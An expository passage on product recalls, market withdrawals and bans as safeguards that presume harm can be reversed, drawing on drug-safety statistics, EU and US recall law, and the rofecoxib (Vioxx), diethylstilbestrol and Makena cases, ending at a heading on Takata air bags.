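# Recalls and market withdrawals as safeguards that presume reversibility

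## What recalls and withdrawals are, and what they take for granted

In a product recall, the maker takes back, repairs or replaces units that users already have, or has them destroyed or disabled, usually because the product has turned out to be dangerous. A withdrawal ends further supply but may leave the units already sold where they are. A ban legally prohibits making, selling or using a whole class of product. All three are backstops, meant to catch harms that earlier safeguards, mainly testing, have missed. Regulators know that testing is incomplete. They let companies sell a drug that a couple of thousand people have taken, or a kettle based on the maker's own risk analysis, partly because a bad product can be taken off the market again, though how far that is true depends a good deal on the product.

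### What testing misses

Suppose a company gives a new medicine to 3,000 people and none suffers liver failure. The risk may still be above zero. If the true risk per person is p, the chance that none of the n people in a trial is affected is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death to use it, and said it was valid for n above 30.

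For 3,000 people the bound is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. If a million people then take the medicine, as many as 1,000 could suffer liver failure, and this would still be consistent with the trial's results. A harm that strikes one person in 10,000 will not appear in about three-quarters of trials of this size, yet it will strike about 100 of the million users. The company would need to enrol about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

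Liver failure is easier to detect than many harms, because even one case in a healthy volunteer stands out. Harms such as heart attacks also occur in people who don't take the drug. Suppose 1% of the people in a trial would have a heart attack within a year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. With 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, the company should expect about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, in roughly one trial in five. But among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

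Real trials often have fewer than 3,000 people. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is a guideline agreed by European, Japanese and American regulators for drugs used in the long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions. It envisages about 1,500 people in total, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. It states that trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000. It accepts much less certainty from the one-year group. If none of those 100 people has a serious reaction, the true risk over the year could still be 3%, by the same rule of three.

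Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, reviewed the public assessment reports for 498 new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median medicine had been tested in 1,787 people, or in 333 if it was an orphan drug, one for a rare disease. By the rule of three, the upper bounds on the rate of a side effect not seen in those groups are about one in 600 and one in 110. The median for vaccines was 9,772. Across all medicines, the yearly median fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017. Only 54% of the ordinary medicines for chronic use demonstrably met the six-month standard, but the reports gave no six-month figure for more than a third of them, so part of the shortfall may be due to incomplete reporting.

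A six-month trial cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop, however many people it enrols. Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues, whose work The Hospitalist reported, noted that most pivotal trials behind US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Patients may then take these drugs for decades.

The people in trials also differ from those who later take the drug. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, point out that volunteers may be unusually careful of their health, or unusually ill, or may have failed on other treatments. Random assignment keeps the comparison within the trial fair, but it doesn't make the volunteers resemble the eventual users. Those users will also take other drugs, and a drug that blocks the enzyme that clears a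 second drug can raise the second to toxic levels. A thousand drugs make nearly half a million pairs, which is too many to test.

Misuse can also lead to a withdrawal. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) identified 95 drugs that left the market in at least one country between 1950 and 2013 with deaths among the documented reasons. For twelve of them the deaths followed overdoses, and for two they came from interactions with other medicines. Makers of ordinary goods face the same problem when a scented candle looks like a cake or a child takes a cigarette lighter for a toy.

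Serious safety problems that emerge after approval are fairly well documented for drugs. Ross, Nicholas Downing and their colleagues followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of them had a safety event after approval, over a median of 11.7 years. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Regulators mostly respond to a late discovery by telling doctors about it. They rarely remove the drug, which is the last step after label changes, contraindications and letters to prescribers.

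Tests before sale are usually lighter outside medicine, but they can be light within it too. Nearly all medical devices that contain AI reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require makers to test the device prospectively on people. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The early recalls can be read as a sign that the safeguard works, since the faults were found soon after clearance, but 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three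 years.

Regulators deliberately accept less testing before sale in exchange for later correction. The ICH guideline records that Japan would accept as few as 500 trial patients because it required post-market surveillance, the collection of reports and data on harm after a product goes on sale. Bouwman and colleagues found the same pattern in Europe. Medicines with a standard licence had been studied in a median of 1,349 people, compared with 487 for medicines with a conditional licence, which obliges the company to supply more evidence later. The first million users become, in effect, the large trial that was too expensive to run. This is defensible if someone is monitoring those users and can withdraw the medicine.

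### Recall, withdrawal and ban in law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), its general safety law for consumer goods, draws the line between recall and withdrawal at the shop till. A recall is any measure that aims to get back a product that consumers already have. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. The definition of recall mentions only return, but the remedies go further: the firm must normally offer the consumer a choice of at least two from repair, replacement and refund, and a simple repair may be a software update that the consumer installs. (The EU's AI Act has its own version of the pair, in which disabling a system can count as recalling it.)

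American usage is less tidy. The US food and drug rules (eCFR, *Title 21*) define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action against. "Correction" covers repair, relabelling, destruction and even the monitoring of patients, so a recalled product can stay where it is. The same rules use "market withdrawal" for minor matters such as routine stock rotation. Drug safety researchers use "withdrawal" for something much more serious. Onakpoya and colleagues count a drug as withdrawn when its maker pulls it or a regulator revokes its licence, and they note that other writers call the same event a ban or a recall. Their definition is more useful because it specifies that supply has stopped.

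A ban can apply to more than one manufacturer. Under the EU regulation, the European Commission can prohibit a product, or a whole category of products, that presents a serious risk if other EU procedures cannot deal with the risk and only Union-wide action will remove it. Each ban must have an end date. It normally covers exports too, so that firms cannot ship abroad what they may no longer sell in the EU. A ban on sales does not by itself recover products already sold.

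European law gives the maker the duty to start a recall, and the maker must act immediately once it has reason to believe that a product is dangerous. An importer must step in if the maker has not, and national authorities can order a recall. The FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* lists three ways a recall can start in the United States: on the firm's own initiative, at the agency's request, or by an order under a statute. Such orders are available only for some products, among which the FDA lists controlled substances, biological products, human tissue products, medical devices and foods. The agency cannot order a recall of most ordinary prescription drugs, so it must persuade the company, seek seizure, or take action against the licence.

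Nearly all recalls are therefore legally voluntary rather than ordered. The word "voluntary" is a little misleading, since the regulator has often just told the company that its product breaks the law. European recall notices are not allowed to use "voluntary" or "precautionary", or to mention that nobody has reported an accident, because such phrases seem to make consumers take the risk less seriously. Withdrawals can also be voluntary, or can follow from the loss of a licence if the product needed one, which a toaster, for example, does not. Public authorities impose bans, which are compulsory, though an industry may agree to one in advance.

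### Seven conditions for a recall that works

Recall law describes what firms must do once a recall begins. The recall will put things right only if other conditions also hold, and seven conditions cover most of what is needed.

1. Someone notices the harm. A parent sees that a night light has scorched the wallpaper.
2. Someone traces the harm to the product. Forty wedding guests fall ill, and a doctor has to work out that it was the prawns and not a virus going round.
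3. Someone has both the power and the will to act. A supermarket manager can clear a shelf within the hour; a customer who spots the broken glass in the jam can only complain.
4. Someone can find the units. A shop with loyalty-card records can telephone everyone who bought a certain heater, and a market trader who took cash cannot.
5. Someone can remove or fix them. A pushchair fits in the back of a car on its way to the shop, while faulty wiring sits behind plaster.
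6. The harm stops when the units are gone. Taking away a wobbly ladder ends the falls, but taking away a leaking oil tank leaves the oil in the garden.
7. Users can manage without the product. A family can go a month without a toaster, and cannot go a week in January without its only boiler.

A recall needs all seven conditions to hold, so it is more likely to fail than it seems. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all seven would hold a little less than half the time. This figure only illustrates how quickly small chances of failure compound, because real conditions are not independent. For example, a firm that keeps poor sales records is probably also slow to read its complaints.

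The first two conditions depend heavily on alert individuals. Of the 95 drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, 79 were withdrawn on the evidence of case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient or a few. Case reports are good at catching strange, sudden harms. A doctor is much less likely to write one about an elderly smoker's heart attack, which is the sort of harm that trials also miss. Harms can also take years to recognise. A study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. To help bring harms to light, European law requires manufacturers to keep a register of complaints and report any accident in which their product has killed or seriously injured someone.

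The party with the power to withdraw a product is often not the one most willing to do so. The maker usually sees the complaints first but has the most to lose, and Onakpoya and colleagues count the financial loss from a withdrawal as an incentive against it. A regulator has less to lose but may learn of the problem late, and may, like the FDA with most drugs, lack the power to order a recall.

Product law has put most of its effort into finding the units. European manufacturers must mark their goods with a batch or serial number, and every firm in the supply chain must be able to name, for six years, the businesses it bought from and sold to. The Commission may set up a fuller tracing system for products that look especially risky. American guidance to firms, reprinted by CustomsMobile, recommends enough coding to identify each lot and sales records that are kept for longer than the product's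 expected use. These records work well for tracing goods from factory to warehouse to shop, but they tend to end before the buyer's home. Firms that hold customers' contact details must use them to give direct notice of a recall. Often firms have no such details and must rely on posters, websites and the press.

A buyer who hears about a recall still has to act on it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness* judges a recall by whether it reduces the hazard, tells consumers of the problem and encourages them to act. The last criterion implies that telling consumers may not be enough, since most consumer recalls end with an errand for the buyer, and people put off errands.

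The US federal rule on planning a recall, which FindLaw reproduces, has a list that comes close to the seven conditions. It names five factors: the assessment of the health hazard, how easily people can identify the product, how obvious the defect is to a user, how much of the product remains unused in the marketplace, and whether essential products will stay available. The last factor is the same as the seventh condition. The sixth condition has no clear counterpart, but planners can usually take it for granted because a product such as a kettle stops causing harm once it is thrown away.

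### Four things that may or may not be reversible

"Can we take it back?" runs together four questions, and a product can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Supply is the easiest to reverse. A firm stops shipping, shops clear their shelves, and online marketplaces in the EU have two working days to carry out an authority's order to remove a dangerous listing. This works as long as the product comes from a few sources that someone can shut down. If every user can make more of it, stopping the original maker achieves little.

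Possession means the units that people already have, and a recall proper is meant to reverse it. Reversing possession depends on the fourth and fifth conditions, and it can fail long after supply has ended. For example, shops in many countries stopped selling lead paint decades ago, but it is still on the walls of old houses.

American recall law takes some account of whether the harm a product causes can be undone. The FDA puts a recall in Class I if the product is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, and in Class II if the harm would be "temporary or medically reversible" or if serious harm is only a remote possibility. For medical devices, according to the text that CustomsMobile reprints, a "serious" consequence excludes injuries that do not threaten life and are temporary and reasonably reversible. So the most urgent recalls can often do the least for people already hurt.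 They benefit people the product has not yet harmed, and that benefit shrinks with every month of delay. If the harm continues after the product is withdrawn, as with lead in garden soil, a recall does not fully protect even those people.

Users depend on a product when removing it would do them serious harm because they have no ready substitute. A household with a faulty boiler in January can find it, have a fitter remove it, and end the danger of a gas leak that afternoon, yet may sensibly keep it running until the new one arrives. A regulator must likewise weigh the harm of the product against the harm of its absence, and may leave a known danger in place for a while. Dependence also grows after release, as users give up the alternatives and organize their lives or work around the product. Economists count this loss of options as a cost in itself. Surveillance also needs years of wide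 use to gather evidence of a rare or slow harm, so by the time the evidence is good enough to justify a recall, the product may have become much harder to do without.

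## Drugs: rofecoxib and the record of drug withdrawals

Few products are better suited to withdrawal than pills, because the body clears each dose and patients have to go back to a pharmacist for more. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, was especially well suited because patients could switch to other painkillers and large trials were still running while it was on sale. Merck launched it in 1999 and withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, days after a safety board advised stopping one of those trials. By then it had probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States alone.

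### Rofecoxib from approval to withdrawal

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two forms of the enzyme cyclo-oxygenase, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 eases pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's protection against its own acid and can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck therefore designed rofecoxib to block only COX-2. However, blood vessels use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which stops platelets from clumping, while platelets use COX-1 to make a substance with the opposite effect. Blocking only COX-2 could therefore favour clots. People disagree about when Merck first suspected this risk. In *Congress Questions Vioxx, FDA*, a television report on a November 2004 Senate hearing, Dentzer quoted the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty, who dated the company's suspicions to 1996. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, replied that in 1996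 nobody had even a theory of such a risk.

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999, after a six-month priority review. By then about 5,000 patients had taken it, with no excess of heart attacks or strokes, according to the agency's testimony at the same hearing (Kweder, 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). That is more than three times the number in the international guideline for long-term drugs, but too few to reveal a moderate increase in something as common as heart attacks.

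Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), to confirm that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. In it, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the maximum dose for long-term use. There was no placebo group because untreated patients would have been in pain and dropped out. The trial confirmed the stomach benefit. Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, passed on to family doctors the calculation that giving 41 patients rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would prevent one serious event in the stomach or upper bowel. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen, although the two groups spent almost equal time on treatment.

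The trial report, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in November 2000, gave percentages based on only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, disclosed that at least two of the report's authors had known of the other three for four and a half months before publication. Including them raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, a small change compared with the uncertainty (the 95% confidence interval for the full count is 1.68 to 20.13). The omission was more misleading about which patients were at risk. None of the three had a medical reason to take aspirin, and leaving them out made it look as if the danger was mainly to patients who should have been taking aspirin anyway.

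A larger dispute was over what the comparison meant. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, so the naproxen group had unusually few heart attacks. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a third. Mukherjee (2001) also counted strokes, angina and other clots in the same trial and found a relative risk of 2.38 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00), which is lower but based on more events. By the end of 2000, Merck's randomised trials in arthritis and similar disorders had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Pooled, these trials give rofecoxib a relative risk of 2.30, and the choice of comparison drug made no clear difference. Nobody published that total until weeks after the withdrawal. Merck's own pooled analyses had combined heart attacks with other outcomes and had shown a significant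 increase only against naproxen.

The FDA moved slowly. According to Grassley (2004), the senator who chaired the hearing, Merck finished VIGOR in March 2000 and gave the agency the results in June, but the label did not change until April 11, 2002. The new label described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told the senators that doctors went on prescribing the high dose as often as before (Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The agency's defence was that observational studies disagreed and that a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no extra risk at 14 months. Kweder argued that only long placebo-controlled trials could settle the question, and that several were under way. This was a respectable scientific position, but it left millions of people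 taking the drug while the agency waited.

The answer came from APPROVe, Merck's trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps, some of which turn into cancer. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that the trial randomly assigned 2,586 people who had had polyps removed to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for three years. An outside committee that did not know who was taking which confirmed 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clots in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. These came to 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The drug caused about one extra event for every 139 people who took it for a year. Because a placebo does not protect the heart, the naproxen explanation could not apply.

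Merck announced that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Bresalier and colleagues found similar rates in the two groups up to that point, but they made the comparison after seeing the data, and so few events had occurred by then that they could easily have missed a real difference. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most participants for at least a year after they stopped the tablets. It reported a hazard ratio of 1.79 for heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths, with no substantial change over time. The data were consistent with a risk that rose early and lasted for a year after treatment. If so, people who took rofecoxib for only a few months were also at risk.

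Merck contacted the FDA on September 27, 2004, told it of the withdrawal the next day and announced it publicly on September 30. As late as September 22, according to Graham, senior FDA managers saw no rofecoxib safety problem that needed action. Merck therefore acted before its regulator did, and gave up a product that had brought in $2.5 billion the year before. But Merck had also been the first to see nearly all the evidence, and had spent four years arguing for an interpretation that kept the drug on sale.

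### How many people it harmed

Nobody counted the people whom rofecoxib harmed, because a heart attack looks the same whatever caused it. All the estimates multiply three quantities:

extra cases = patient-years of use × usual rate of heart attacks × (relative risk − 1)

The lowest estimate, from an FDA memo by Graham, was 27,785 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) reported that he based it on 92.8 million prescriptions. The memo described a study of patients in Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan, later published as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (2005). In the published version, the odds of serious heart disease were 1.47 times as high on the standard dose of rofecoxib as on its rival celecoxib, and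 3.58 times as high on larger doses. The second figure is uncertain because only ten of the 8,143 people with heart disease were taking a high dose.

Graham called this estimate extremely conservative. For the Senate, he used relative risks from Merck's own trials, about 5 for the high dose and 2 for the standard one, and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases. American pharmacists had filled 106.7 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose, so (relative risk − 1) averages 0.824 × 1 + 0.176 × 4, or about 1.5. Graham took the usual heart attack rate, 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 patient-years, from other studies of people on painkillers. These figures give his range if total use was about 7.3 million patient-years, or 25 days per prescription.

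The weak point is the usual rate of heart attacks the estimate assumes. Comparison patients in the trials that supplied the relative risks had far fewer, at 1.5 per 1,000 patient-years in VIGOR and 2.7 in APPROVe. Applying the actual difference in rates between the groups in each trial to the same 7.3 million patient-years gives about 33,000 extra heart attacks. This is probably too low, since APPROVe excluded people with a recent heart attack or uncontrolled blood pressure, and doctors prescribed rofecoxib to many such people. A range of 30,000 to 140,000 seems fair for the United States, and the evidence does not narrow it much further.

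Estimates of deaths are weaker still. Graham thought that 30% to 40% of those affected had probably died, but APPROVe, in which ten people died in each arm, was too small to settle the question. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a British study of medical records, gives the largest figure in circulation, potentially 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure comes from multiplying more than 80 million users by the excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. Those patients took the drug for 2.4 years on average, but many of the 80 million must have taken it for only a few weeks.

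CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004) reported that Gilmartin dismissed the estimates as speculation. Dentzer quoted Kweder's objection that they came from a spreadsheet and ignored the drug's benefits. She was right about the benefits. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year in VIGOR, rofecoxib prevented about 24 serious stomach events and added about six heart attacks. A heart attack is usually worse, but a doctor could reasonably have chosen rofecoxib for someone with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart. Withdrawing the drug removed the danger, but it also meant doctors could no longer make that choice.

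### Why ending supply was enough

Patients still had tablets at home after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, but this hardly mattered, because most had no more than a few weeks' supply. The body clears half of a dose in about 17 hours, so about 3% is left three and a half days (five half-lives) after the last tablet. Merck did not have to trace tens of millions of people or persuade them to return their tablets, because patients who missed the news would find out when they asked for more.

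*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* drew on a network of European health record databases, in which rofecoxib use peaked in early 2004 and then fell rapidly. Researchers found 685 heart attacks in people taking the drug, none of them after 2005. The absence of later cases shows only that people had stopped taking it, which is what a withdrawal is meant to achieve.

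*The Tell-Tale Heart* looked for a population-wide effect in admissions to two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006. Heart attack admissions rose well above their usual level eight months after rofecoxib's launch. The excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal, although withdrawal could not restore heart muscle that had already died. The timing suggests an effect, but two hospitals are a small sample and other factors affect heart attack rates. A sharp fall within a month also fits poorly with the final APPROVe data, in which the risk may have lasted a year after treatment stopped.

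Other withdrawals have ended use less completely. Lane (2022), in *How can evidence-based medicine (EBM) methodology support drug withdrawals?*, examined nine products withdrawn from the European market, permanently or temporarily, between 2012 and 2016. She and her colleagues at Britain's Drug Safety Research Unit counted users in France, Germany and the UK before and after, multiplied the drop by published rates of harm, and estimated that the withdrawals prevented 3,020 adverse reactions a year. Use did not always reach zero within 12 months, partly because one sedative was phased out gradually and perhaps because the databases did not reliably distinguish withdrawn versions of a drug from versions still on sale.

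Some newer medicines never leave the body. Elevidys, a gene therapy made by the American company Sarepta, treats the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy with a single infusion that carries a gene into muscle cells. In July 2025, after two teenage boys had died of liver failure following treatment, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipments. The company refused, agreed three days later, and within another week resumed supply for boys who could still walk. The pause protected patients who had not yet had the infusion, but doctors could not remove the treatment from those who had, whereas surgeons can at least try to remove a faulty implant.

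### How long withdrawals take

Rofecoxib stayed on sale for four and a half years after Merck finished VIGOR. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) allows a comparison with other drugs. The three Oxford researchers searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases for medicines withdrawn because of side effects. They began with 644 products and removed herbal and over-the-counter remedies, purely commercial withdrawals and a few others. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the first published report of the side effect and the first withdrawal in any country. The median gap between the two was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960.

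A review on deaths by Onakpoya and colleagues included 81 drugs launched after 1950. Within a year of the first reported death, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country. Another 15% were withdrawn in the second year, while 47% stayed on sale everywhere for more than two years. A related review by the same team, *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covered only products withdrawn from every country where they were sold. The median delay for those products was one year.

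| Products covered | Number | Delay before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn in any country because of a side effect | 462 | Median 6 years from the first report; 3 years if launched after 1960 |
| Withdrawn in any country, with deaths among the reasons | 95 | More than 2 years from the first reported death for 47% of those launched after 1950 |
| Withdrawn in every country of sale because of a side effect | 40 | Median 1 year from the first report |

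The figures are compatible because the reviews cover different drugs. The worldwide review left out drugs launched before 1950, including old remedies whose dangers took generations to be documented. Doctors had used one, ethyl nitrite, for 127 years before anyone reported a death. All but one of the review's 40 withdrawals came after 1979. Manufacturers started 27 of them on their own, and a company that gives up on a drug usually stops selling it everywhere at once. The most clearly harmful drugs are also likely to be withdrawn soonest and in the most countries, while countries argue for years over doubtful cases. The one-year median therefore shows the safeguard at its best, and it covers only about one in nine of the withdrawals the team found for that review.

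Of the full list of 462 products, only 43 (9.3%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country. Part of this difference is harmless, because some drugs may have been sold in only one country, and Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each had been on sale. Some drugs, though, stayed on sale in one country after another had withdrawn them. The diabetes drug troglitazone (Rezulin) left the British market in December 1997 because it destroyed some patients' livers. Graham testified that it stayed on the US market until March 2000, with closer monitoring of patients that he called utterly ineffective. A death from the painkiller metamizole was recorded in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, Sweden let it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. African countries recorded 63 withdrawn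 products, against 309 in Europe, and only 4% of African nations have even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety.

For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to first withdrawal is 10 years, compared with 18 for the whole list. The figures for recent drugs look better than they should, because slow withdrawals have not happened yet. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could appear in the review only if it left the market within about nine years. Despite this bias towards faster withdrawals, the time between first report and withdrawal showed no consistent fall. Doctors and regulators seem to have become quicker at noticing side effects but not much quicker at acting on them.

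### What the lists leave out

The median delay covers only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it excludes harmful drugs still on sale, however long their delays have been. The review of 462 products also excluded withdrawals that were officially only commercial. The maker of the antidepressant nefazodone gave commercial reasons, although European regulators removed the drug because it damaged the liver. Less than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 have been withdrawn, which could mean that the FDA rarely approves harmful drugs or that such drugs are rarely detected after approval.

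The delay before a withdrawal is also measured from the first published report, which comes after the first cases of harm. In most countries doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the regulator, but *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Doctors may forget, lack time, not know how the system works, be unsure that the drug was to blame, or have conflicts of interest. Training and payment both increase reporting. Companies can also keep cases from becoming widely known. Eight people died after taking dithiazanine iodide, a treatment for worms, but medical journals described only two of the deaths. Onakpoya and colleagues found the other six in a company brochure.

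Better reporting of side effects would have done little to reveal rofecoxib's risk. In the APPROVe trial, the drug added about four heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. A doctor with 50 patients on it would have seen roughly one extra heart attack every five years, and would have been unlikely to blame a painkiller. But researchers who later searched European health records found that a strong link between rofecoxib and heart attacks was detectable by the third quarter of 2000. They knew what to look for, which made their task easier than real surveillance, but a regulator who had just read the VIGOR results would have known too.

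### Weak evidence and lost drugs

Regulators and companies can withdraw a drug too readily as well as too late, and the evidence behind most withdrawals is thin. It consisted of case reports for 71% of the 462 withdrawn products and animal studies for 11%. Few suspected reactions are properly tested. Of 63 that five medical journals described in 1997, 52 had no detailed follow-up. The evidence for withdrawals has improved. Case reports supported 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% among those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the second figure covers only 26 products.

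Later events sometimes support a decision made on weak evidence. Asthma deaths fell markedly after New Zealand removed the asthma drug fenoterol, and a rare, painful muscle disease largely disappeared after the supplement L-tryptophan came off the market in 1989. In other cases, the drug probably did not cause the suspected harm. The American maker of Bendectin, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects it allegedly caused. Large studies found no such effect. The same combination of ingredients returned to American pharmacies in 2013, after thirty years in which pregnant women had no approved drug for the condition.

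Withdrawing a drug can also deprive patients with other diseases of a useful treatment. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it around 1960, but it now treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under strict controls. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that manufacturers look for other uses in which a withdrawn drug might do more good than harm. They also want temporary suspensions while researchers review the evidence quickly, which would reduce the harm from both withdrawing a useful drug and leaving a dangerous one on sale. Suspending a drug does little harm if patients have a good alternative but is dangerous otherwise.

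### Less testing now, withdrawal later

Since 1992 the FDA has had a procedure, called accelerated approval, that explicitly accepts less testing before sale because the approval can be withdrawn later. A drug for a serious condition can go on sale if it improves a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a further trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. The procedure began with AIDS drugs, because many patients would have died during the years it took to get full results.

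Makena, a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early, failed its second trial. In the first trial, of 463 women, about 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011, treating later birth as a sign that the babies would be healthier. The second, confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, and in March 2019 the company announced that it had found no benefit. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and serious problems in newborns were no less common with the drug.

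The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the agency ended the approval in April 2023. American women had therefore been taking an apparently useless drug for four years after the results came out, and for twelve in all. The manufacturer's side pointed out that the first trial had enrolled American women at high risk, more than half of them Black, while most women in the second lived in other countries and fewer of them gave birth early. But the approval had helped cause this difference and had made the drug harder to test, because once Makena was standard treatment in the United States, few women there wanted to risk getting a placebo.

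Onakpoya and colleagues argue that accelerated approval calls for equally accelerated withdrawal. In December 2022, Congress moved in that direction by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and by shortening the procedure for removing a drug. The agency has also shown that it can act quickly. In November 2023 it gave accelerated approval to Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, based on the antibodies it produced. In August 2025 it suspended the licence with immediate effect, after reports that the weakened virus in the vaccine had caused illness much like the disease, including a fatal case of brain inflammation. European regulators had reviewed the vaccine a month earlier and kept it on sale with warnings.

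### Diethylstilbestrol

Rofecoxib harmed the people who took it, and the danger largely passed once they stopped. The pattern was different with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. The mothers themselves seemed well. A trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago showed in 1953 that the drug did not work, but many doctors kept prescribing it for nearly two more decades.

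In 1971 the Boston gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and two colleagues described eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with a vaginal cancer that doctors almost never saw at that age. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant with them, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Eight patients were enough to establish the link because the cancer was so rare. If DES had made a common cancer somewhat more common, doctors might never have connected it with a drug the patients' mothers had taken twenty years before.

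In November 1971 the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women, which ended new exposure in the United States fairly quickly. By then between five and ten million Americans had been exposed, counting mothers and children, and some of the exposed daughters had not yet been born. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 develops the cancer. Other effects are far more common. By age 45, about 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with about 16% of similar women whose mothers had not taken the drug. The drug had left the mothers' bodies within days or weeks of the last dose, years before most of the daughters could have discovered that anything was wrong.

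## Goods in private hands: Takata air bags and infant sleepers

Patients on a withdrawn drug run out of tablets within weeks, but a car may last for twenty years and pass through several owners, and a baby's sleeper may sit in an attic until the next child arrives. Ending supply does nothing about products people already own, so a recall's success depends on whether the maker can find the owners and whether they then act. The largest vehicle recall in American history involves air bags from the Japanese supplier Takata, which have killed at least 28 people in the United States.

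### How the inflators burst

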